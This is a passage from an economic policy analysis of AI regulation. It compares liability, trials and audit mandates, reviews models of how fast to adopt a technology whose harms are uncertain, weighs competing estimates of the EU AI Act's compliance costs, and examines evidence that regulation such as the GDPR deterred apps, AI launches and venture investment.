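A trial makes limited liability more effective. Once the company knows that the harm is real and large enough to wipe out its revenue, it has nothing to gain from selling. In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favoured combining mandatory trials with liability, without requiring developers to get approval. This policy reaches the optimum whenever a trial is worth running, but if immediate release would have been better, it wastes the first period.

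The two versions apply to different situations. Approval is more useful when developers sincerely underestimate the danger, because liability will not restrain them enough. Testing combined with liability is more attractive when they understand the danger but could never pay for the damage. In the 2026 version, capped trials followed by approval also work when liability is limited, but the developer in its main model has already built the algorithm.

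Economists discussed this choice long before modern AI. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with regulation based on who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to administer.

For hiring software, the main weakness of liability is probably that rejected applicants are unlikely to sue if they never learn that software made the decision. For frontier models, the bigger problem is that a catastrophe could cause more damage than even a very large company could pay for. Developers usually know their own systems better than regulators do, which favours liability. Administrative costs also favour liability, because courts deal only with alleged harms, while an audit mandate imposes costs on harmless systems too.

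Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally an improvement. Regulators lack perfect information, and under liability alone, companies that might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay take too little care. California's SB 813 combines the two in a mild form by giving recognised audits some weight in court.

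### Does waiting teach anything?

Trials are useful because people can act on the results. The case for caution is stronger if nobody can undo a release. How much stronger depends on whether people will discover the harm without widespread use.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and a sector that has switched may then be unable to go back. A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the current risk of disaster multiplied by the chance of being stuck and the lasting cost of being stuck.

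In this model, each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, whether or not anyone uses the technology. The numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If no disaster occurs, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and the most dangerous should wait about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

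If the technology grows 1.8 points faster, the wait rises to almost 60 years. A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows with its capabilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. This result holds only if the potential damage exceeds the technology's output. In sectors with smaller potential damage, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

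In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies bear only part of the damage AI causes, so they adopt it too early. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this. A single tax for all sectors cannot change the order in which sectors adopt AI, which is a problem when the most dangerous uses are also the most attractive to companies. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors adopt freely while the others wait, and see this as support for the EU's list of high-risk uses.

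Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. Here harm comes to light only when people use the technology, and the chance of detecting it rises in proportion to adoption. Let *b* be the benefit at full adoption, *d* the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the initial probability that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. If society can reverse adoption, it should adopt fully at once whenever

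μ ≤ (1 + δ)*b* ÷ (*d* + δ*b*).

(The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own derivation gives a plus.)

Suppose the benefit *b* is 10 per period, the harm *d* is 40 and the discount factor δ is 0.9. A planner who could not learn from adoption would adopt only if the probability of harm were below 25%. With learning, the limit rises to about 39%. At a probability of 30%, full adoption has an expected payoff of 10 − 12 = −2 in the first period. There is also a 70% chance that the technology proves safe and brings another 10 in the second period, which adds a discounted expected value of 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3. The total is 4.3, so the planner accepts the expected early loss to learn whether the technology is safe.

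The answer changes if adoption is irreversible. At a 20% probability of harm, Gans's equations imply that a planner who cannot learn from adoption should adopt fully, while one who can should start at about 69% of full scale. At 26%, the planner who cannot learn should adopt nothing, while the one who can should start at about 47%. The ability to learn therefore makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a mildly pessimistic one more willing to adopt. Gans compares these cases with "lab learning", which needs no adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this kind of learning.

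| How people discover harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for optimists; faster for some pessimists |
| Without use | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

The comparison is with a planner who has no way to learn.

Guerreiro and colleagues also assume in their main model that people learn through use and can reverse a release, yet they recommend a trial in cases where Gans would recommend full adoption. Much of the difference comes from how quickly information grows with the number of users. A release to a tenth of the population has a tenth of a full release's chance of detecting harm in Gans's model, while a small trial in Guerreiro and colleagues' model reveals more than its proportional share of the information.

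The better assumption depends on the harm. A few hundred applications are enough to show that a hiring tool rejects women twice as often as men. A fault that seriously harms one user in a million has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a trial of 10,000 people. Gans also doubts that laboratory tests can predict how people will change their behaviour in response to AI. A new social media algorithm might look harmless at first and still have broad effects once millions of people use it. For harms like these, careful monitoring after release may reveal more than an audit beforehand, provided somebody can still withdraw or change the system.

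### Limits that rise as the regulator learns

A regulator may not know which of these learning processes it faces. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the policy with the best worst-case result when the regulator cannot predict what a developer will discover, or when. They find that it combines a flat entry fee with a hard limit on how far the developer may go, with no further charge below the limit.

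Below the limit, the developer can respond freely to what it learns. It is more eager to continue than the regulator, so any news bad enough to make it stop would make the regulator stop too. The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", where every month without an accident might make a developer just confident enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same evidence would stop. A tax that rises steadily with research does not rule this out, and in the worst case the resulting losses are unbounded.

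If the regulator is also learning, it should adjust the limit based on its own beliefs, not the developer's, so it would need enough expertise to interpret the evidence itself. An audit could help by giving the regulator information that the developer would otherwise keep private. This differs from certifying that a product meets a fixed standard.

The flat fee is a weak point. In the basic model, it equals everything the developer would expect to gain if the developer learned nothing new, so a regulator that overestimated this gain could drive the developer away. In an extension where the regulator doesn't know the developer's payoff, Koh and Sanguanmoo reduce this risk by basing the fee on the lowest gain the regulator considers possible.

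Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, drop the fee and allow people to learn both from use and from the passage of time. The regulator caps how far the technology can scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. A developer may expand more slowly than the cap allows, since it cannot reverse an expansion and might learn something alarming later. They show that society does at least as well when the developer does this, and that, among policies with the best worst-case guarantee, the adjustable cap is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

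Guarding against the worst case can sacrifice large benefits when that case is unlikely. This approach makes the most sense for frontier models and the least for hiring software, because the harms of hiring software are easier to estimate and an employer can usually stop using it.

### The cost of the trial

The analysis so far leaves out fixed costs, which matter a great deal for audits. Trials and audits both have fixed costs, which are much the same for 16 users as for 16,000. Guerreiro and colleagues exclude these costs from their model, but say in a footnote that including them would leave some algorithms neither tested nor released.

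Sometimes an algorithm should be neither tested nor released. In the earlier example, the best trial brings society an expected gain of 158, so a trial with fixed costs of 200 is not worth running. The algorithm is also too risky to release without a trial.

The more worrying case is a trial that is worth its cost to society but not to the developer. This is unlikely in the model, because the developer charges users everything the algorithm is worth to them. Using society's estimate of the risk, the developer's expected revenue from the trial and the possible full release is about 475. But the estimates in the previous section suggest that AI companies receive at most 8% of the value of consumer chatbots. At that share, expected revenue falls to 38, or 44 if the developer is certain that its algorithm is safe. If the trial had fixed costs of 60, the developer would abandon the algorithm in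 either case, and society would lose a net gain of 98.

The other models also leave out companies that are too reluctant to adopt. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies keep all the output the new technology produces. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator, and Gans considers only what a planner should do. These assumptions fit a frontier developer racing its rivals better than they fit a small vendor with a useful tool and thin margins. For that vendor, a subsidy might do more good than a better-designed approval rule. If the government paid the 60 in the example, the trial would go ahead and society would keep the 98, less any cost of raising the money.

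## What does it cost to comply with an audit mandate?

The audit costs in the examples so far are assumptions. A real company pays the auditor, pays its own staff to gather records and run tests, repairs the faults that turn up, and may need lawyers to work out which rules apply. It can also lose sales while it waits for a result. The audit cost of 8 in the running example covers all of these except the lost sales.

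The cost of an audit mandate includes only the spending that the mandate adds. A careful developer would test its software for accuracy anyway, so the cost of that testing doesn't count. It also matters whether a cost recurs with each product, because a company can spread the expense of setting up internal procedures over all its products but has to document each one separately.

### What the European Union expected

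The most detailed estimate comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission ordered while drafting the AI Act. The study takes a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, lists the tasks needed to meet five proposed requirements, and estimates the hours each task would take. Testing accuracy and robustness was the most expensive requirement, at €10,733, and checking the training data was the cheapest, at €2,763. All five came to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost. Staff hours for the listed tasks account for €10,977, and the rest pays for a fifth of an extra employee's time, security testing and additional data.

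The study values an hour of staff time at €32, which most experts at one of its workshops considered too low for AI specialists. Doubling the wage would raise the total to about €53,000.

Renda and colleagues also deduct 36% for "business as usual", meaning work that companies would do without the law, which lowers the €29,277 to €18,629. But the deduction is only about 9% at the level of preparedness they estimated for 2020. The rest comes from assuming that other industries will move closer to the IT industry by 2025 as they get used to the rules. That would make compliance cheaper, but companies would have no reason to learn the rules without the law.

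These sums cover meeting the requirements. Having an outside body confirm compliance costs another €23,000, made up of €4,800 in staff time for the paperwork and €18,200 for about 50 hours of the assessor's work. The assessor's fee is about a third of the total of €52,277. If the product already needs a safety assessment, doing both together cuts the €23,000 to €16,800. Providers that assess themselves avoid the assessor's fee but still have to do the paperwork.

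The study leaves out the cost of external legal advice, delay and correcting faults that an assessor finds. A company that has to retrain its model might spend more on that than on the audit. Correcting faults also prevents the harm they would cause, so spending less on it is not necessarily better.

### Is a quality management system a new cost?

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which is a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. Renda and colleagues estimate the following costs for a company with 100 employees.

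| Cost | No existing quality system | Existing quality system | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 | Once |
| Outside audit of the system | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 | Once |
| Information security system and its audit | €62,550 | €62,550 | Once |
| Training and system documents | €4,800 | €4,270 | Once |
| Product documents and their outside review | €13,000–37,500 | €13,000–37,500 | For each product |
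| Follow-up audit | €9,000 | €9,000 | Every year |
| One employee to run the system | €62,400 | €62,400 | Every year |

The last row is doubtful for companies that already have a quality system. According to the study's own text, these companies would employ such a person anyway, which would cut their yearly cost from €71,400 to €9,000.

A company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to bring its first product to market, plus the yearly costs. Each additional product would add €13,000 to €37,500, so a company with five products would pay about €49,000 to €96,000 per product. These figures come mainly from one health software specialist at Philips, although six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey judged them the most realistic. They probably fit a medical device better than a tool for sorting job applications.

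Mueller concluded in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a small or medium-sized company could pay up to €400,000 to comply for one high-risk system. He wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal as too restrictive. Mueller counted the quality management system as a new cost, but Commission staff had left it out of the official impact assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*, they said most companies making AI systems already had one, so including it would be "misleading".

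Each side generalises from a different kind of company. Most established medical device makers already have a quality system, but Renda and colleagues expected small firms to be less likely to have one. For a start-up selling its first exam-grading tool, nearly all of the compliance cost would be new.

An EU official told Tech Monitor that the €400,000 claim was false because Mueller had confused the official impact assessment with the supporting study. CEPS, which led the study, made a similar complaint in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) and suggested that he had added a year's maintenance of €71,400 to the highest set-up cost. But the study itself adds the two costs, giving a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no quality system, and €216,000 to €319,000 for one with 50.

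The €400,000 figure is therefore a fair upper estimate for such a company's first year, but much too high for later years. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that this cost would consume 40% of the profit of a company with a turnover of €10 million and a 10% margin. The continuing cost of €71,400 a year would consume about 7%.

### How €2.4 billion became €31 billion

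Mueller's best-known estimate was that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. That figure matches the sum of the study's upper estimates for 2021 to 2025, assuming that the law covers every AI system and that no company already meets any of the requirements. CEPS objected to both assumptions because the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study put at 10% of the total, and companies already do some of the required work. With both corrections, the upper estimates for those years total €2.4 billion. Outside assessments would add about €2 billion if every high-risk system needed one, but the adopted Act does not require that.

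CEPS was defending its own work, but it was right on both points. The 10% high-risk share is the weaker part of its answer. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study with funding from the Bavarian government, used a language model and human reviewers to assess 628 German AI start-ups. Of the 559 it could classify, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use. This is a share of companies, so it doesn't translate directly into a share of systems or spending. If a quarter of AI spending were high-risk, the €2.4 billion would become about €6 billion, still a fifth of Mueller's figure.

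Companies did not spend these sums between 2021 and 2025, because the high-risk duties start only in December 2027. The totals also exclude benefits. The UK Government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that the 2021 study covers only compliance costs, not effects on trust or the wider market.

### Estimates for smaller companies

Estimates of the cost depend heavily on the method used. *The AI Act*, a 2022 paper from the consultancy Intellera by Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, compares three methods for a modelled company with 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and €23.2 million in revenue. Treating all its revenue as the value of its AI and applying the 2021 study's percentage gave a cost of €3,977,779, equivalent to the work of about 71 full-time employees. Applying the percentage to research and development spending gave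 €610,947. Pricing the software and staff time the company would actually need gave €301,200, or €229,444 with help from EU-supported innovation centres and testing facilities.

The first result is implausible for a company of this size. The 17% was a share of development cost, and selling more copies of a product doesn't require more documentation. Intellera advises companies on adopting AI, so it has some interest in presenting compliance as a manageable problem that needs expert help.

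In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations on behalf of the AI industry. Providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, along with 10% to 20% of their managers' time. One medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000, and legal technology companies reported costs of €200,000 to €300,000 a year. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study, puts the minimum annual cost for small and medium-sized companies at about €200,000.

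The interviewees were predicting the cost of complying with unfinished standards, and they stood to gain from looser rules. Kilian has interests on both sides, as a board member of the German AI Association and the head of a company that tests AI systems.

*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) gives the highest recent figure for a small company, an initial cost of €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 employees. Bonefeld-Dahl runs DIGITALEUROPE, an industry lobby group. The lower number is the top of the 2021 study's range. The higher one appears to be the sum of the legal technology companies' €300,000 a year, the medical company's €200,000 for certification and the €100,000 for staff, but Kilian and colleagues do not describe any company that expected to pay all three.

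Bonefeld-Dahl also puts the yearly cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion. In the 2021 study, that number is the upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, while the figure for the EU is €726 million.

| Source | Interest | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues | Worked for the Commission, which proposed the law | One system for a year, after deducting usual practice | €18,629 |
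| Renda and colleagues | As above | First year and first product, 50 employees, no quality system | €216,000–319,000 |
| Mueller | Think tank opposed to the proposal | One product from a small or medium-sized company | Up to €400,000 |
| Pellegrino and colleagues | Consultancy that advises on AI | A company with 150 employees | €229,444–3,977,779 |
| Kilian and colleagues | AI industry association; lead author runs a testing company | Yearly costs that companies expected | About €100,000–300,000 |
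| Bonefeld-Dahl | Industry lobby group | Initial cost, 50 employees | €320,000–600,000 |

Much of the disagreement between the estimates arises because they refer to different things. A company with good procedures might pay tens of thousands of euros a year for each system, while a newcomer with one product might pay €200,000 to €400,000 in its first year. If the owner captures 16% of a system's value to society, the system would have to be worth about €116,000 a year for the owner to recover €18,629. It would have to be worth almost €1.9 million for the owner to recover €300,000 in one year.

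### American estimates

A California bill, AB 1018, would have required developers of software used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit to assess the software's effects every year, with third-party audits from 2030. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*, quotes the state's fiscal analysis, which estimated that the bill could cost state agencies a combined hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The University of California's health system alone expected to spend $42 million at the start and about $24 million a year after that. The estimates were high partly because the bill defined an automated decision system broadly, and the State Water Board warned that the definition could cover Excel workbooks.

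For private companies, Rinehart asked four AI models to read the bill and estimate the work involved. Most estimates were between $2 million and $6 million per company over ten years, with a full range of $620,000 to $8.3 million. The highest total is hard to reconcile with the highest first-year cost for a developer, $132,000. A company that spent that much in the first year would have to spend about $900,000 in each of the next nine to reach $8.3 million, although compliance usually costs most at the beginning. Rinehart, a critic of the bill who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, calls the figures rough, and they are weak evidence even for the order of magnitude.

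Rinehart had used the same method on New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers. The models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $150 to $250 an hour, the first year would cost roughly $160,000 to $700,000, excluding any auditor's fee. Even $7 million, ten times the higher figure, would be 1.4% of revenue for the smallest company the Illinois law covers.

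### Waiting for auditors and standards

Waiting for an audit causes a loss separate from the audit's cost. Renda and colleagues cite a French security certificate for IT products as a benchmark for AI assessments. It costs €25,000 to €35,000 and takes around three months. In the running example, at a captured share of 0.25, a three-month wait would lose society 7 per continuing deployment, almost as much as the audit's cost of 8.

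In the EU, companies would have to queue for the notified bodies that carry out outside assessments. Renda and colleagues reported in 2021 that sufficiently qualified ones were "in extremely short supply". Under the rules for medical devices, these bodies seldom if ever tested software products directly, because they lacked the expertise, could not test software exhaustively, and worried about the legal consequences of missing a fault. A shortage also lets assessors charge more, at least in the early years.

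Companies that assess themselves don't have to join this queue, but they still need the technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. Kilian and colleagues counted about 35 planned standards for the AI Act in early 2025. The vote on the quality management standard was due on 29 July 2026, four days before the high-risk rules were originally meant to start, and the Commission's review could take several more months.

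The European AI industry group EAIF (2025) said companies would need at least 12 months to put the standards into practice. A company that waited for the final text could not have been ready in time, while one that started early might have had to redo the work.

The EU eased this problem by postponing the rules, but the delay also left stand-alone high-risk systems without the required checks for another 16 months. An earlier version would have tied the start date to a decision by the Commission, and the German AI Association (2026) complained that companies could not plan around that. The final law sets fixed dates.

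Uncertainty about who must comply adds to the cost. The appliedAI Institute could not classify 69 of its 628 start-ups, partly because classification depended on how customers would use the product. Kilian and colleagues expect many companies outside the high-risk category to follow its rules anyway, to reassure customers and reduce their legal risk. Those companies would then bear some of the mandate's cost for systems that legislators meant to exempt.

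Illinois needs far fewer auditors, but they must be able to judge the safety practices of the most advanced AI companies. Bramwell (2026) describes them as members of "a profession that does not exist" in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* California's criteria for recognising expert auditors are not due until the day the Illinois requirement begins. A shortage in Illinois would probably lead to high fees or hurried audits rather than delayed releases.

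### Can AI do the compliance work?

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI will make AI regulation cheaper. The two legal scholars say they disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both expect future systems to run safety tests, write up the results, watch for incidents and report them to regulators. This would help small companies most, since large ones can already afford compliance departments.

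One proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause under which a regulation takes effect only once AI tools have brought the cost of complying below a set level. In the running example, with a captured share of 0.16, a mandate with an audit cost of 8 lowers welfare by 1.5. The mandate breaks even at a cost of about 7.4, and at a cost of 4 it raises welfare by 6.4, assuming the cheaper audit prevents as much harm. The drawback is that the harm continues until the tools are ready, so a trigger is poorly suited to rare catastrophes that might happen before then.

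Some compliance costs will remain. O'Keefe and Frazier expect them to be larger than the law professor Paul Ohm does, who predicts that they will fall almost to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish the administrative cost of producing paperwork from the substantive cost of redesigning a product to meet a standard. AI can draft a technical file quickly, but a company still has to wait for missing standards and for a qualified assessor. An independent auditor would also need a way to check evidence produced by the client's AI.

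In the 2021 study's estimate for a single system, staff time accounts for about €23,800 of the €29,277 total cost. If AI halved the cost of staff time, the total would fall to about €17,400. The €7,764 for human oversight would be the hardest part to cut, because the law requires people to be able to supervise the system.

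## How much useful deployment do audit rules deter?

Compliance costs do the most damage when they stop someone from deploying a useful system. Of the AI audit mandates described so far, only New York City's is in force, and employers there don't have to report the tools they decided not to use. The European and Illinois duties have not taken effect, so nobody can yet compare deployment before and after them. The evidence has to come from managers' stated plans, AI products that companies withheld from Europe, and older rules for apps, drugs and medical devices.

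### What managers say they would do

*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) reports an August 2019 experiment on 1,245 American managers in health care, retail and transport, all at businesses with at least 50 employees. Each manager read that early adopters of AI were starting to benefit from it, then read a second paragraph chosen at random. The control group's paragraph mentioned concerns such as bias and safety but no law. The other four groups each read about one kind of regulation. The managers then said how many business processes they would use AI for over the next year, from 0 to "10 or more". The average answer was 3.4.

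| Second paragraph | Change in number of processes | As a share of the average | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proposed federal law on AI disclosure | −0.55 | −16% | Yes |
| The industry's own regulator | −0.39 | −11% | No |
| Existing liability, employment and civil rights law | −0.62 | −18% | Yes |
| California's privacy law | −0.44 | −13% | Yes |

The first text, the closest to an audit mandate, described the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have made companies disclose how they built their AI systems and report to a government agency on the systems' safety, accuracy and bias. The estimated fall of 16% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 31%.

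Managers responded at least as strongly to a text about laws that already applied to them. It added no new duty or cost, and only reminded them that careless or discriminatory use of AI could lead to a lawsuit. The experiment therefore seems to measure unease about legal risk at least as much as concern about the expense of complying. None of the texts mentioned a price, so a real audit fee could deter more managers than the texts did.

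Lee and colleagues conclude that rules from an industry's own regulator deter less than a general law. The evidence for this is weak, because the two estimates differ by only 0.17 of a process, which is less than the standard error of either. The regulator texts also had little in common. Health care managers read that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would examine AI products before sale, while transport managers read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers to innovation. The FDA text described the strictest rule in the experiment, yet it reduced planned use by only about 3%. Health care managers may take FDA approval for granted, or expect their suppliers to deal with it.

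Retail managers planned 23% to 28% fewer uses of AI, regardless of which text they read. The drop was concentrated in companies with revenue below $10 million. The sample included no firms as small as the thirty-employee cleaning company in the first section.

Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices*, the research team's summary, notes that the findings concern intentions, not behaviour. The average manager spent about seven minutes on the survey and had no money at stake. More than three-quarters said their business already used machine learning, although the survey's introduction put the share of companies with any AI in their processes at 47%, so some may have answered loosely. None of the texts significantly reduced the planned AI budget, but managers who read about the general law allocated 3 percentage points more of it to developing a strategy,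 mostly at the expense of staff training and purchased software.

All four texts also made managers attach more importance to safety. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), the version of the study published in a law and economics journal, examines these ethical concerns alongside plans to adopt AI. A manager who plans fewer uses and takes more care over each could be doing what the legislator hoped for.

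Managers in the survey reported how many uses they planned, but not which ones they would drop. In the illustrative example from the second section, the mandate leads firms to drop 16% of their systems. If they drop the least valuable ones, each is worth less than $16,000 and causes $20,000 of harm, so the mandate raises average welfare by $3,600. If they drop systems at random, the lost ones are worth $50,000 on average, and the mandate lowers average welfare by $3,100.

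### AI products withheld from Europe

Companies have delayed or withheld some AI products in the EU, but they have mostly blamed privacy and competition law. For the broadest count, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the AI governance research centre GovAI collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. Of these models, 11% (about 41) reached the EU later than the United States or not at all.

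The figure for the UK was 7%, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. She reports that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, caused most of the regulatory delays in Europe, and that GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any during the period. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act but kept a close copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the gap of four percentage points doesn't isolate the effect of either law.

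Markeviciute (2026) reported in Euronews that the study showed data protection rules "stalling AI adoption" and leaving 11% of releases delayed or blocked. The data do not fully support this, because the GDPR accounted for most of the regulatory delays but not for all 11%, and a late release need not reduce adoption if Europeans can use another model in the meantime.

Individual cases fit the same pattern. In June 2024, Meta said that upgrades to its Llama AI would not reach Europe for the time being, citing GDPR compliance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 also rested on privacy law. In June 2026, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, for keeping its new Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple said that regulators had rejected all its proposals, and it gave no launch date (Stan, *For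 the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, 2026). The EU held Apple responsible for the delay (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026).

In one case, press reports did link the late arrival of a ChatGPT feature to the AI Act, which bans some AI that infers people's emotions. Taylor Wessing points out that this ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions. OpenAI announced in October 2024 that it was releasing the feature across the EU. Doubts about the law might have delayed the feature even if the law allowed it. But those doubts would have been about a ban, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of an audit.

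Companies' explanations for late launches are weak evidence, because a company gains from blaming a law it wants changed. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, many European policymakers believe that American companies delay launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. According to Euronews (2025), regulation does not explain every late launch but is an increasingly important cause.

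Jackson (2025), in *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, cites experts who say the EU is willing to accept delayed AI products for the sake of privacy and safety. Europeans' loss from these delays is probably modest when they can use rival products. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that having any generative AI tool at all was worth $124.50 a month, and somebody who waits three months for one model while using its competitors loses far less. Some of the loss may outlast the wait, however. Euronews notes that by the time a product reaches the EU, users elsewhere have well-developed ways of working with it and sometimes already earn money from it.

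GovAI's data cover four of the richest developers in the world, whose decisions to delay attract press coverage. A small vendor that never starts building an exam-grading tool would not appear in any list of late launches. The EU's high-risk duties also had not taken effect by the end of the period, so the data could at most have captured companies preparing for them.

### What happened to apps after the GDPR?

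The GDPR imposed compliance work on a huge number of small software developers at once, though it was not an audit mandate. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The law took effect on 25 May 2018. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter until the third quarter of 2017, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. By the end of 2018, the store had lost almost a third of its apps.

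The apps that left around that time accounted for only about 3.3% of usage. Among apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of other apps. If the GDPR caused these exits, it mostly removed apps that few people used, and it removed intrusive apps at almost twice the rate of others.

The fall in new apps was more serious. Janßen and colleagues estimate that entry dropped by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40.0%. Developers seem to have given up almost as large a share of future successes as of failures, which is close to the random case in the example above and suggests that they could not reliably predict which apps would succeed.

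To estimate what users lost, Janßen and colleagues built a model of demand in which apps can partly replace one another, and removed 47.2% of the apps at random. Consumer surplus, the value to users beyond what they pay, fell by 32%. This long-run figure assumes that every remaining app comes from the period of lower entry. The loss shrinks to 17.5% if developers have a little foresight, meaning a correlation of 0.12 between an app's expected and actual quality. That correlation best matches the fall in successful apps. If developers have no foresight but apps are much closer substitutes than estimated, the loss is about 13%.

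The 32% loss comes to $28.74 per user per year. Janßen and colleagues value the privacy improvement at $1.13 to $11.25, using other researchers' estimates of how much people dislike intrusive apps. The $28.74 figure depends on their estimate of how users respond to prices, in which they have little confidence. Allowing for a little foresight would cut the loss to about $16. They also calculate that if users' true surplus was less than 28% of the estimate, the store had too many apps to begin with, and some of the lost entry was a gain.

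The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of apps unaffected by the GDPR. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7% and 50% of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign of the law's global reach, but one would expect the same pattern if the cause were unrelated to European law, such as Google removing apps.

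Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, propose that Google's removal of outdated apps was such a cause. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support a recent version of Android, and then began removing outdated ones on a large scale for the first time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect, and another half a million by the end of April. Apple's store, which had already been removing old apps, saw no similar drop. Downloads from app stores rose by about 16% between late 2017 and late 2018.

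These objections badly weaken the claim about exits, because quarterly data cannot separate apps that left in April from those that left when the law took effect at the end of May. They weaken the claim about new apps less. Kollnig and Binns suggest that Google's stricter reviews and new search methods also discouraged entry, but Janßen and colleagues show that entry on Apple's store had halved by late 2018 too. The decline on both stores began before the GDPR took effect, which is consistent with developers anticipating the law but also with an unrelated slump.

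Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law clearly deterred some apps, though it is uncertain whether it halved the number of new ones.

The GDPR raised developers' costs and also limited how they could use personal data for advertising, and 38% of the developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. An audit mandate would add a cost without restricting how a product makes money. But that cost, €200,000 or more for a newcomer's first high-risk product, is probably far more than a typical app developer spent on privacy compliance.

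The finding about unpredictable success is the most relevant to AI. In the running example, each firm knows what its system is worth, so the fee stops the least valuable systems. But a start-up that has not yet found customers doesn't know what its AI tutor is worth. If AI products are as hard to judge in advance as apps, a fee charged before launch will stop many good ones, and letting developers pay after their product has found users would do less damage.

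### Investors can leave earlier

Regulation can also stop a product before it exists, if investors decide not to fund the company. Jia, Jin and Wagman studied this in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), using venture capital deals from January 2014 to April 2019. The number of monthly deals in EU companies fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The fall was about 31% for companies that depended heavily on data and 30.3% for those less than three years old.

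Unlike the app study, this study has a comparison group, but a fall measured relative to that group can exaggerate the loss. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals, and investors then move ten from Europe to America. Europe now has 90 and America 110, so Europe has fallen 18% relative to America, although it has lost only 10% of its deals and the world has lost none. Jia, Jin and Wagman found similar results when they compared the EU with the rest of the world excluding the United States, so diversion to America is less likely to explain the whole fall.

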